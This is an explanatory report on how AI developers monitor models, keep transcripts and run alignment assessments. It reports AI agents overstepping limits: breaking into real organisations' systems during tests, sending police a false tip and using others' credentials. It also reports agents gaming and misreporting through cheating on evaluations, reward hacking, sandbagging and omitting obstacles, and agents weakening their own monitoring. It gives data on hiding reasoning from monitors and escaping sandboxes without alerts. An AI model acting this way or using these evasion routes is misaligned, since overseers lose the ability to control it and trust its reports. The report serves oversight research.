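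The account's figures for detection delay describe one replay and one real incident. A more useful disclosure would give the delay for every synthetic attack the system caught and identify those it never caught. If monitors caught eight of ten attacks within an hour and missed the other two, an average over the eight would leave out the two misses.

Realism is probably the hardest condition to meet. A developer that copies an attack from a past incident mostly tests whether its monitors recognise attacks that have already happened. An invented attack may be cruder than what a capable model would do, and nobody has a collection of successful hidden attacks to compare it with. A high detection rate is therefore more convincing if people trying to defeat the monitors designed the attacks.

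### What the stages catch together

GovAI asks about several parts of the process because each can lose a harmful action that the others would have caught. Suppose that monitors cover 90% of a developer's internal use and flag 80% of the harmful actions they read. Later filters pass on 90% of those, and people escalate 90% of what they receive. These rates are invented, but each might look respectable in a published report. Of 100 harmful actions, the following would remain:

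| Step | Share kept | Harmful actions remaining |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monitors cover the work | 0.9 | 90 |
| A monitor flags the action | 0.8 | 72 |
| Later filters pass it to a person | 0.9 | about 65 |
| The person escalates it | 0.9 | about 58 |

The product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.58. The developer would miss about 42 of the 100 harmful actions, even though no step lost more than a fifth of what reached it. If the developer published only how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, outsiders would see a figure of 80%.

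Improving one step has a limited effect because the other steps still lose cases. Even a perfect monitor would raise the share of harmful actions caught only from 58% to 73%. To catch 90% with four equally good steps, the developer would need each step to keep more than 97% of the cases that reach it.

The calculation also assumes that harmful actions are spread evenly across the developer's work, which may be badly wrong. The July attack, for example, began in evaluations that OpenAI's monitors did not cover. If half of all harmful actions took place in the unmonitored 10% of work, monitors could catch at most the other half, and the total in the example would fall from 58% to 32%. A single coverage figure can therefore be reassuring but almost useless, which is a good reason for developers to publish one for each type of deployment.

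Monitoring should be better at catching repeated misbehaviour than a single, well-chosen harmful act. If each harmful action had an independent 58% chance of discovery, an agent that misbehaved three times would have about a 93% chance of being caught at least once. In practice the chances are not independent, because a monitor that misses a trick once may miss it every time.

OpenAI says that rare failures may require prolonged observation. If a model does something harmful in one session out of a million, a developer needs about 3 million sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. If the review system catches 58% of cases, the developer needs about 5 million sessions to have the same chance of detecting one. A few weeks of internal use with no detected cases would therefore be poor evidence that the behaviour does not exist.

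A missed action does not necessarily cause harm, because monitoring is only one protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists it alongside efforts to align the model, isolated environments and safeguards that block actions. A 58% detection rate might be tolerable if the other protections stopped most dangerous actions, but it would be alarming if the developer relied on monitoring to find out that those protections had failed.

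None of GovAI's four figures directly measures whether the monitor can be trusted. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. A monitor might share the blind spots of the agent it reviews. Worse, it might recognise misconduct and choose not to flag it, yet reliably flag synthetic attacks because it can tell they are tests.

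monika_j and Hobbhahn therefore propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test six claims about its monitoring. These include the claims that monitors cover every kind of internal deployment, that they would detect an agent that had gone rogue, and that the monitors are trustworthy. Evaluators with that access could compare the monitors' coverage with the company's own list of running jobs, and follow a synthetic attack all the way to the person who is supposed to respond. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

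## What do complete records fail to show?

A developer could store every transcript its models produce and still not know what they had done. Its monitors may not cover the work, a transcript may go unread for months, or a reviewer may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Some questions, such as why a model acted as it did, can't be answered from any single record. The records are also becoming less informative, because newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning.

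### Work outside the monitored systems

The Hugging Face attack began in evaluations that OpenAI's monitors were not reading. According to Diario TI, outside testers found gaps in the coverage of internal monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic's largest gap was also in its evaluations. In the spring of 2026 the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and it kept expanding the monitoring of its internal agents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, this work missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". In a third-party evaluation, a partner builds or runs the test, sometimes on its own machines. The developer may therefore need the partner's help to see what its model does in the test, whereas it can monitor its own coding agents alone.

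Sometimes an outside testing partner notices a problem before the developer does. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported an incident in its own cybersecurity testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model had taken actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor those tests continuously. It has also extended its own monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

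### Records that nobody read in time

On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. It was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, and one page mentioned the murder and included a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description. The model's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

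Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and stopped the automated test, according to the police account in Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. The tip had gone into a spam folder, so no detective spent time on it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police still criticised the delay. Anthropic could quote the tip word for word in October, so a missing record did not cause the delay.

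Anthropic had found more serious cases that summer. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack, and two days later Anthropic began to search its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that it reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April.

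All six runs took place in tests built by Irregular, an evaluation company. According to its prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the test machines connected. The transcripts had been available for up to three months when Anthropic began its review, and it identified all three incidents by the next day. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the intrusion.

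Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it says it generally used automated reviewers on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample will usually miss a single rare event and can miss a long series of such events.

Suppose a developer reads a random 1% of its sessions and recognises every problem it reads. These rates are invented. A single harmful event then has a 1% chance of discovery. If *n* harmful events occur independently in different sessions, the chance of finding at least one is

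1 − 0.99ⁿ

After 100 harmful events, the developer has about a 63% chance of having seen at least one, which leaves a 37% chance of having seen none. The chance of having seen at least one reaches 95% at about 300 events. With six events, as in Anthropic's July review, it is about 6%.

By the same calculation, if a model misbehaves in one session a day, the developer will take 100 days on average to read one of those sessions. A model that takes 100 harmful actions in a single session still has a 99% chance of escaping notice, because the chance of detection depends on the number of sessions rather than the number of actions.

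A developer can improve on this by reading all its riskiest sessions and sampling the rest, if it can tell which sessions are risky. That would have been difficult here. Anthropic writes that a test with only fictional targets may appear low-risk. The supposedly sealed tests were dangerous because they were not actually sealed, but by that reasoning they would have ranked near the bottom of the list.

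Reading every record is also hard. Anthropic's July review relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the search missed a set of tests that had internet access too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR. SecurityWeek also reported the missed batch. The missed tests contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January 2026, about seven months before the company found the transcripts.

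Anthropic then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The company published that result on 9 September, nineteen days before it discovered the police tip. The two results are compatible, because an invented tip is less serious than a break-in, but a clean result covers only the kind of event the searchers were looking for, however large the search.

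### Records that reviewers misjudged

According to Diario TI, METR found that in one incident involving Mythos 5, a monitor that could read the model's reasoning flagged far fewer of the model's actions than a monitor that could not. This is probably because when a model's reasoning concludes that an action is acceptable, a monitor that reads the reasoning may reach the same conclusion.

In one of Anthropic's July cases, Mythos 5 recognised early in its run that what it was about to do would be a real attack, and wrong, if the internet connection were real. It then concluded that the connection must be simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A monitor that read only the actions would have seen an attack. If it had also read the reasoning, it would have seen an argument that the attack was harmless, and it might have lacked the information about the test needed to reject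 that argument.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a broad study, found that in practical settings monitors did better when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions. The METR result concerns one incident, in which a model had reasoned its way into a mistake, and it does not mean that developers should stop their monitors reading the chain of thought. A developer could use both kinds of monitor and have a person examine the cases where they disagree, although this would cost more and produce more alerts.

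People misjudge evidence as well. OpenAI's staff treated the outage of 4 July as a technical fault. Anthropic's mistakes concerned training environments, which consist of the practice tasks a model attempts during reinforcement learning and the software that scores them. A flawed environment may reward cheating or be impossible to complete honestly. Anthropic's monitors flagged suspect environments and people decided which flags were correct, but by the spring of 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them.

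In April Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use during that month and required repairs before reinstating them. It later found that some human reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

The harm from such a dismissal may only appear months later, in the finished model's behaviour. To study this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its isolated environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scores. Neither the same model before this training nor the released models that Anthropic tested behaved as badly. The experiment concentrated many flawed environments in one training run, so it probably exaggerates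 the effect of a few that slip through. Still, when a reviewer wrongly clears a flawed environment, training goes on to reward the cheating.

Reviewers also have to be careful with records the agent wrote. Anthropic's published case studies of misaligned agents include altered records, a hidden code change and a mislabelled transcript.

### Questions that no single record can answer

Suppose an agent is repairing a developer's monitoring software and introduces an error that makes the software skip some transcripts. The developer has a complete log of the session and a reviewer finds the error. She knows exactly what the agent changed and when, but she does not know why. At least four explanations fit the log:

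| Explanation | What the developer should find elsewhere |
|---|---|
| An ordinary mistake | Similar errors, about as often, in unrelated code |
| A misunderstood instruction | Fewer errors when someone rewrites the instruction |
| A shortcut learned in training | Other cases where the agent made a test easier to pass |
| Deliberate sabotage | More errors where they weaken oversight than elsewhere |

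All the evidence in the right-hand column comes from outside the session. To compare two explanations for an error, a reviewer multiplies the odds she held before reading the log by how much more likely the log is under one explanation than under the other. If a deliberate error and an honest one would leave exactly the same log, that multiplier is one. So if 1 in 200 errors of this kind is deliberate, the chance of sabotage is still 1 in 200 after she reads the log, however carefully she reads it.

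The chain of thought can help a reviewer judge a model's intent if the model wrote down a plan, but it may not have. In July 2026 AISI reported tests of five leading models, with 475 runs each, in which all five cheated on cybersecurity tasks. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the models often did not reason about the cheating in writing. When AISI asked them afterwards, they identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI does not think that they were trying to deceive anyone. Still, a reviewer who finds no sign of bad intent in a transcript has learned little, because the models often cheated without leaving one.

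OpenAI reported that its own agents had weakened its internal monitoring during routine engineering work. The company had the transcripts but wrote that "we don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior," according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. The models might not have understood why the monitoring mattered, or they might have tended to avoid monitoring in particular.

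To tell the two apart, OpenAI planned to use the transcript as a starting point for experiments on the model. It would restart the agents from the same point many times, examine their activations and build paired evaluations. A pair might be two nearly identical tasks, where a careless agent would remove a monitor in one and something unrelated to safety in the other. An agent that removed both equally often would seem careless. If it removed the monitor much more often, carelessness would be a poor explanation.

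Anthropic changed its interpretation of its July incidents within about a month. On 30 July it described them as closer to an operational failure, including a fault in the software around the model, than to an alignment failure. The models had, after all, been told they were in a simulation. By 31 August it also saw two alignment failures. One was motivated reasoning, since the models may have interpreted evidence of a real internet connection in a way that let them keep believing in the simulation. The other was recklessness, because they were willing to do harm to solve a test. Between the two dates, the company had more time to study the transcripts and learned of AISI's incident, but the transcripts had not changed.

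Two organisations can also disagree about why models behaved as they did. Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested after AISI's incident, and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models realising that they were being tested. Only the first explanation would be reassuring about how these models behave in ordinary use.

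Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder still to see in a log. Suppose a model correctly answers 40% of the questions in a test of dangerous biological knowledge. That may be the best it can do, or it may be able to answer 80% and be underperforming deliberately. In either case, the log records the wrong answers but not the answers the model could have given. If the model is underperforming, the developer might choose safeguards meant for a less capable one.

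AISI published a test of ten methods for detecting sandbagging in December 2025. Some of the hardest cases involve models that are unaware of their own flaw. Taylor (2026), a summary of the AISI report *Loss of Oversight*, includes some of AISI's model organisms among its examples. Researchers deliberately train these models to have a flaw so that they can test methods for finding it. If a model does not know that it is underperforming, its reasoning will contain no plan to underperform, and it cannot confess when asked.

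Some patterns become visible only across many sessions. Suppose that agents make 1,000 changes to a developer's safety software and 1,000 similar changes to other software. Reviewers later find 30 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. Each error looks ordinary on its own, but if the true error rates were equal, a difference this large would occur by chance only about once in 500 times. If each group had only 100 changes, with three errors in the first and one in the second, the developer couldn't tell whether the difference was due to chance.

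Even the larger result would not prove sabotage, because safety software might be harder to write. The developer would need to compare tasks of similar difficulty and check whether other models showed the same gap. It could do this only if it had recorded which model made each change and what the change was for. Even the best monitor would miss the pattern if it read one session at a time.

### Records that are becoming harder to read

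AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that monitoring should detect honest mistakes as well as unauthorised actions.

In May 2026 AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues on how monitorability and other parts of oversight might change. They drew on the literature and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-profit groups and universities. They examined five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its internal computations, the way it stores memories, and training meant to make it honest. For each, they asked what current methods depend on and how that could be lost.

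The experts identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could deteriorate. For example, current agents usually store their memories and send messages to each other as text, which people can read. Future agents might instead use lists of numbers that people can't read. Future models might also do all their reasoning internally, which researchers call latent reasoning, and the developer would then have no chain of thought to read. The experts disagreed about whether developers will adopt such designs. They also disagreed about whether developers who couldn't read a model's reasoning could still prevent harm by monitoring its actions and using safeguards that block or reverse them.

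AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concludes that oversight depends on features of today's models that are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them, and that newer methods are not yet ready to compensate. But it also says that existing methods largely work well on current systems. Jordan Taylor, the report's first author, took a similar view in a personal note: "When AIs deliberately do bad things, they can usually be caught." Taylor mentioned two ways to catch them, monitoring the chain of thought and the model's own admission.

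Seven months later AISI had measurements. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gave the main figures. OpenAI had separately measured how well its models could control their reasoning text when told to, and Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reported the results. The table combines the two sets:

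| Property | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need (AISI) | At most about 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Instructions to alter the reasoning text that the model followed (OpenAI) | 1.7% (GPT-5.5 Thinking), 16.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 60.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave a simulated isolated environment that succeeded without an alert (AISI) | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (a model AISI calls DERWENT) |

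The maths test matters because a monitor can read only the reasoning that a model writes down. If a model has to write to solve a hard problem, it will probably also have to write to plan complicated sabotage, and a monitor can read that plan. The harder the problems a model can solve without writing, the more it could plan unseen. But the test used competition mathematics, and nobody knows how closely skill at that matches skill at planning sabotage.

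OpenAI's figures show the most abrupt change. In an earlier study, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chain of thought even when told that someone was monitoring it, and concluded that this was unlikely to be a major risk at the time. Astra's 60.9% contrasts with that finding, though it applies to fairly short reasoning of roughly a thousand tokens. AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still found it very hard to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In both sets of tests, the researchers told the models to control their reasoning, and AISI gave no figure for how often models do so unprompted.

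The 45% in the last row needs even more care, because AISI instructed the models to try to escape and gave its monitor only their actions, not their reasoning. The figure comes from the weakest of the simulated environments and from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. It also excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions. The rise from under 15% to 45% is a reason for concern about monitors that see only actions, but it is not an estimate of how often Anthropic's models escape in practice.

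Models may also write down less of their reasoning when they know it is being monitored. OpenAI found that its agents produced noticeably less reasoning text after the company told them that a monitor was reading it. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon model is harder to monitor than its predecessors.

OpenAI expects this to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at the company (2026) traced the causes to particular stages of development. Models that had learned to predict text better could reason better without writing, as could models with certain designs. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be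 harder to monitor in this way. Developers make these changes to build better models, so they are unlikely to reverse them just to keep the reasoning readable.

A less readable model also makes good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. The count alone doesn't show whether Astra behaved better or revealed less of what would have led to a flag.

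However, when OpenAI's agents tried to weaken monitoring, their reasoning remained readable, and METR found no evidence that a model had successfully falsified its reasoning. AISI itself considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### Why keep records that may not prevent harm?

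Records are still worth keeping even if they don't prevent an incident. Anthropic discovered the January break-in about seven months afterwards because it still had the transcript, and it could then tell the victim. OpenAI's investigators, and later outside experts, could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack from transcripts that nobody had monitored at the time. Developers can also recheck old records with a better monitor or use them to answer new questions.

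Old transcripts also help measure the decline in readability. AISI warns that some of this decline could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track the properties that oversight depends on. A developer that has kept its earlier models' transcripts can give a new model the same tasks and compare how much of its reasoning each model writes down.

Somebody must have a reason to begin this kind of investigation. Anthropic started its July review because another company had announced an attack, and it found the missing batch only because METR needed transcripts. Investigators who want to know why a model acted as it did may also need the model itself, to restart it from the same point and change one detail at a time. A developer that keeps the transcript but deletes that version of the model can still establish what happened, but it loses one of the few ways to test why.

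## What is an alignment assessment, and how much can it establish?

In an alignment assessment, a developer tests how a model behaves in situations the developer chooses, whereas a log covers only the situations the model happened to meet. The developer can give the model a chance to cheat, change one circumstance at a time, and compare the results with a written account of how the model should behave. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their main findings in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its tests and safeguards.

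### From transcripts to scores

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model would, like the coding agent in the earlier example, make a failing test easier instead of fixing the program. The developer can start with the transcripts it already has. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview drew on pilot use of the model and on reward hacking during training, according to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of part of the system card. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, and weakening a test would be a typical case.

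Transcripts may not contain the situation the developer cares about, so it also builds simulated ones. OpenAI keeps fixed sets of tasks with defined criteria and gives the same tasks to each generation of models. Its system cards for the GPT-6.2 models, published in November 2026, cover five kinds of failure:

- getting around restrictions, for example by attacking systems outside the task
- misleading users about obstacles that prevented the model from finishing
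- destructive actions, leaks of sensitive data and use of permissions the agent was not given
- carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents
- breaking the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

For the shortcut, such a task might give the model a broken program, a failing test and an instruction not to edit the test. The score would be the share of attempts in which the model edited it anyway.

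A fixed task can only measure a failure that somebody has already thought of, so OpenAI also gives AI agents a large amount of computing power and has them look for ways a model might misbehave. The auditing agent changes the task, watches how the model responds and uses the response to plan its next attempt. It might make the program harder to repair, or mention that the engineer needs the result within the hour. OpenAI's auditors have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. When an audit reveals a failure that the fixed tasks would have missed, OpenAI confirms it and writes a new task to measure it in later models.

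Anthropic ran an automated audit of Mythos Preview too, and added tests by outside organisations and separate studies of destructive actions, honesty and invented facts.

Someone then has to decide what counts as a failure. Anthropic scores how well its models follow Claude's Constitution, while OpenAI uses the Model Spec for part of its testing. The engineer's session would be easy to score because she had forbidden the edit. If she had said nothing about the test, the scorer would have to judge whether changing it was reasonable, and two careful people might disagree. If the scorer is a model, it may also share the assumptions of the model it scores, particularly if the same company trained both.

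The published results are mostly comparisons with an earlier model. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 adhered to the Constitution better than Sonnet 4.6, resisted misuse better and showed less risky behaviour on its own initiative. It also flattered users less and invented fewer facts. It was slightly worse at resisting harmful standing instructions and a technique in which the user writes the beginning of the model's answer. Overall, it was less well aligned than the more capable recent models in Anthropic's Opus and Mythos classes.

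GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi interpreted the similar scores as bad news because he expects tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder as models improve. A developer whose scores stay level may therefore be falling behind.

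### From scores to a judgement of risk

A model can score better than its predecessor on an alignment assessment and still be more dangerous. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, but also as probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Suppose an older model does something harmful in 10 sessions out of a million and causes 1 unit of damage each time. A newer model does so in 2 sessions out of a million, but because it has more access and skill, it causes 20 units of damage each time. The expected damage per million sessions rises from 10 units to 40, even though harmful sessions are a fifth as common.

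The developer therefore needs a separate argument to get from test scores to risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes this argument about misalignment in eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they probably could not do much harm in secret even if they tried. The next three are that the flaws Anthropic knows about would do little expected harm, that severe, pervasive flaws it doesn't know about are very unlikely, and that flaws that appear only in particular contexts would do little expected harm. Two more claims concern safeguards that would limit the damage. The last two are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that the risk of someone deliberately building a flaw into a model is low.

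Most of the alignment assessment's work comes in the third claim, where it is one of four grounds:

| Ground | Anthropic's conclusion about severe, pervasive unknown flaws |
|---|---|
| Experience with its earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training designed to produce misaligned models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The way it trained the models in question | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |
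| All four together | Very unlikely |

Four grounds together can support a stronger conclusion than any one of them, provided that they could not all be wrong for the same reason. These grounds overlap somewhat. Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models presumably comes in part from earlier assessments, so if its assessments always miss a certain kind of flaw, both the first and fourth grounds would look stronger than they are.

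Anthropic is also less sure how much the safeguards would help in the worst case. It considers them "likely" to prevent catastrophe from known flaws and from flaws limited to particular contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model had a severe flaw that affected all its behaviour.

Anthropic's planned assessments left its risk rating at the lowest level, and accidents in badly isolated tests later led the company to raise it, which suggests that the assessments carried limited weight. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, reported no new concerning alignment properties and repeated the company's earlier rating of the risk from Claude Fable 5 as "very low". Six days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. The August report raised the rating to "low", and the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributed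 the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures.

There is no agreed way to turn this evidence into a rating. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, argues that the companies' claims about risk are not standardised enough for anyone to verify or falsify cleanly. Cotra adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. In November Anthropic again rated the misalignment risk as low, this time for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agreed but complained that Anthropic's marginal risk judgements were still "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then decides how it feels about the total.

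### Can an assessment find a flaw that is there?

A clean result is worth only as much as the assessment's ability to find flaws. Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability *p* that its new model has a serious hidden flaw. Its assessment would find such a flaw with probability *d*, and never raises a false alarm. If the assessment finds nothing, the probability that the flaw exists falls to

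p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If *p* is 10% and the assessment finds 80% of such flaws, a clean result lowers the probability to about 2%. If it finds only 20%, the probability falls only to about 8%, so the developer has learned very little. A system card would describe both clean results in the same reassuring way.

Developers estimate *d* with model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a flaw. Because the researchers know what the flaw is, they can check whether people who haven't been told can find it.

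In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective. They wrote documents describing imaginary errors in the software that scores a model's answers during training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on these documents, then rewarded it for exploiting some of the errors. The model went on to exploit other errors that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from the software. They also trained it not to admit to this aim.

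Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its answers, did not find it.

This is good evidence that an assessment can uncover an aim that a model conceals, and that the assessors' access matters a great deal. It is weaker evidence that an assessment can uncover flaws that arise by accident. The successful teams could search the training data for the documents that had taught the model about the errors, but a developer whose scoring software really had a fault would not normally have trained its model on a description of it. Assessors were also less successful in the sandbagging test that AISI published in December 2025, where they could not reliably tell the deliberately underperforming models from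 the ordinary ones.

A few successes would not show that an assessment is reliable. A method that detects three out of four flaws has about a 6% chance of finding ten out of ten. To rule out a mediocre method, a developer needs many model organisms with different flaws, and these should come from people trying to make the assessment fail.

### Anthropic's retired goal

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap of February 2026 included a goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", with a target date of 1 October 2026. Anthropic promised to keep the public Constitution in line with the version it used in training and to check a representative sample of training data and rewards against the Constitution. It also promised to assess its models systematically, using interpretability as well as behavioural tests, and to publish the results. Anthropic would "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that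 the models were aligned, probably by testing its assessment on misaligned models designed to defeat it.

Under the goal, Anthropic would finish an assessment before publicly releasing a model significantly more capable than those in the previous Risk Report. For an internal model with notable new risks, it would finish the assessment within a reasonable period after internal use began. These internal models included any significantly more capable model that the company used for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

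Anthropic expected to succeed, with high confidence in the parts of the goal that did not depend on interpretability and moderate confidence in the rest. It acknowledged at the time that it had done only limited red-teaming and would need to do more before calling the work thorough. In July it changed the wording on when it had to update the public Constitution but left the rest unchanged.

Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, eighteen days after the target date, having done much of what it promised. The Constitution was public and up to date, every assessed model had a score for adherence to it, and all recent system cards included interpretability evidence. The company had also tested its arguments on model organisms and published the findings in its Risk Reports, "though not as extensively as we had intended when drafting this goal."

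Anthropic had stopped the routine check of training data because it found nothing that other reviews were not already catching. That reason is sensible, but it depends on the quality of the other reviews. Anthropic later discovered that some of its reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments, which makes it less reassuring that other reviews were catching the same problems. The check also covered only Anthropic's main models, though the company had planned to extend it to others in high-stakes use, including models that exist only inside the company.

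The shortfall in red-teaming is more important, because red-teaming would have shown how far to trust the rest of the goal. It was also the part that nobody outside Anthropic could measure. On the same day, Anthropic declared another goal complete, for an automated system that tries to defeat its safeguards against biological weapons. It had promised to match the best efforts of outside participants, and it reported that the system equalled or beat them in all 24 comparisons. The alignment goal used the word "thoroughly" but included no such test. Anthropic could have said how many model organisms it would build, who would design them and how many its assessment had to catch.

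Anthropic says that it retired the goal while it considers which goals are most effective for alignment, and that it will publish more of its thinking. It also says in the roadmap that it will try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it cannot carry them out. Its explanation does not make clear whether it retired this goal for that reason. The remaining promise is to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. Alignment is now the only one of the roadmap's four main areas without a dated goal of its own. The roadmap still lists consistent, systematic alignment audits among the things Anthropic expects to have by the time its systems can automate the work of large research teams.

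### When a model recognises the test

The main objection to alignment assessments is evaluation awareness. A model that recognises it is being tested may behave as it thinks the tester wants, and its score is then weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

A model that gets better at recognising tests can look safer without behaving any better in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and in 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a fifth of the developer's tests, it will misbehave in 8.2% of them. If the next version has the same two rates but recognises four fifths of the tests, the figure falls to 2.8%. Measured misbehaviour would fall by about two thirds, with no improvement for customers.

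OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in 2025 that the rate of evaluation awareness they measured had risen from 2% to 20.6%. In its November 2026 system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. According to thezvi, GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware, sometimes without mentioning it. Researchers usually measure awareness by counting how often a model refers to a test in its reasoning, so they miss cases where it recognises the test without saying so. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. A lower count in a future model might therefore mean that the model is better at hiding its awareness.

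Awareness of being tested does not always make a model behave better. OpenAI studied models that often metagame, meaning they reason about how someone will judge them instead of about the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Their experiments suggest that this is partly because of what a model thinks the test is for. For example, a model that believes it is in a test of skill might treat a warning as an obstacle to get past.

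Anthropic's break-ins are a real example of this. The models that caused the harm had mistaken the real world for a test. A developer that teaches its models to expect tests everywhere may make them careless in real situations.

One reply to the objection is to make the tests more realistic. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and lets different models continue from the same point. For coding work, a second model simulates the tools' responses, using a copy of the code and a record of what the real tools returned. The task is real, and it contains fewer of the clues that reveal an invented test. But the simulated tools sometimes respond inconsistently, and a capable model may notice. OpenAI expects its models to get better at spotting such faults, so later models may recognize tests that earlier models took for real use.

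OpenAI's study also found that the models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. Test scores can therefore help to rank models even when they don't accurately predict how often each one will misbehave. A ranking helps a developer choose between two versions, but it doesn't establish that the better one is safe enough.

The other response is to rely more on evidence from real use, where there is no test to recognise. Transcripts from training and internal work provide this evidence, but with the gaps in coverage and detection described earlier. They also come from OpenAI's own researchers, who may use a model quite differently from its customers. And no responsible developer can wait for the most serious failures to appear in real use.

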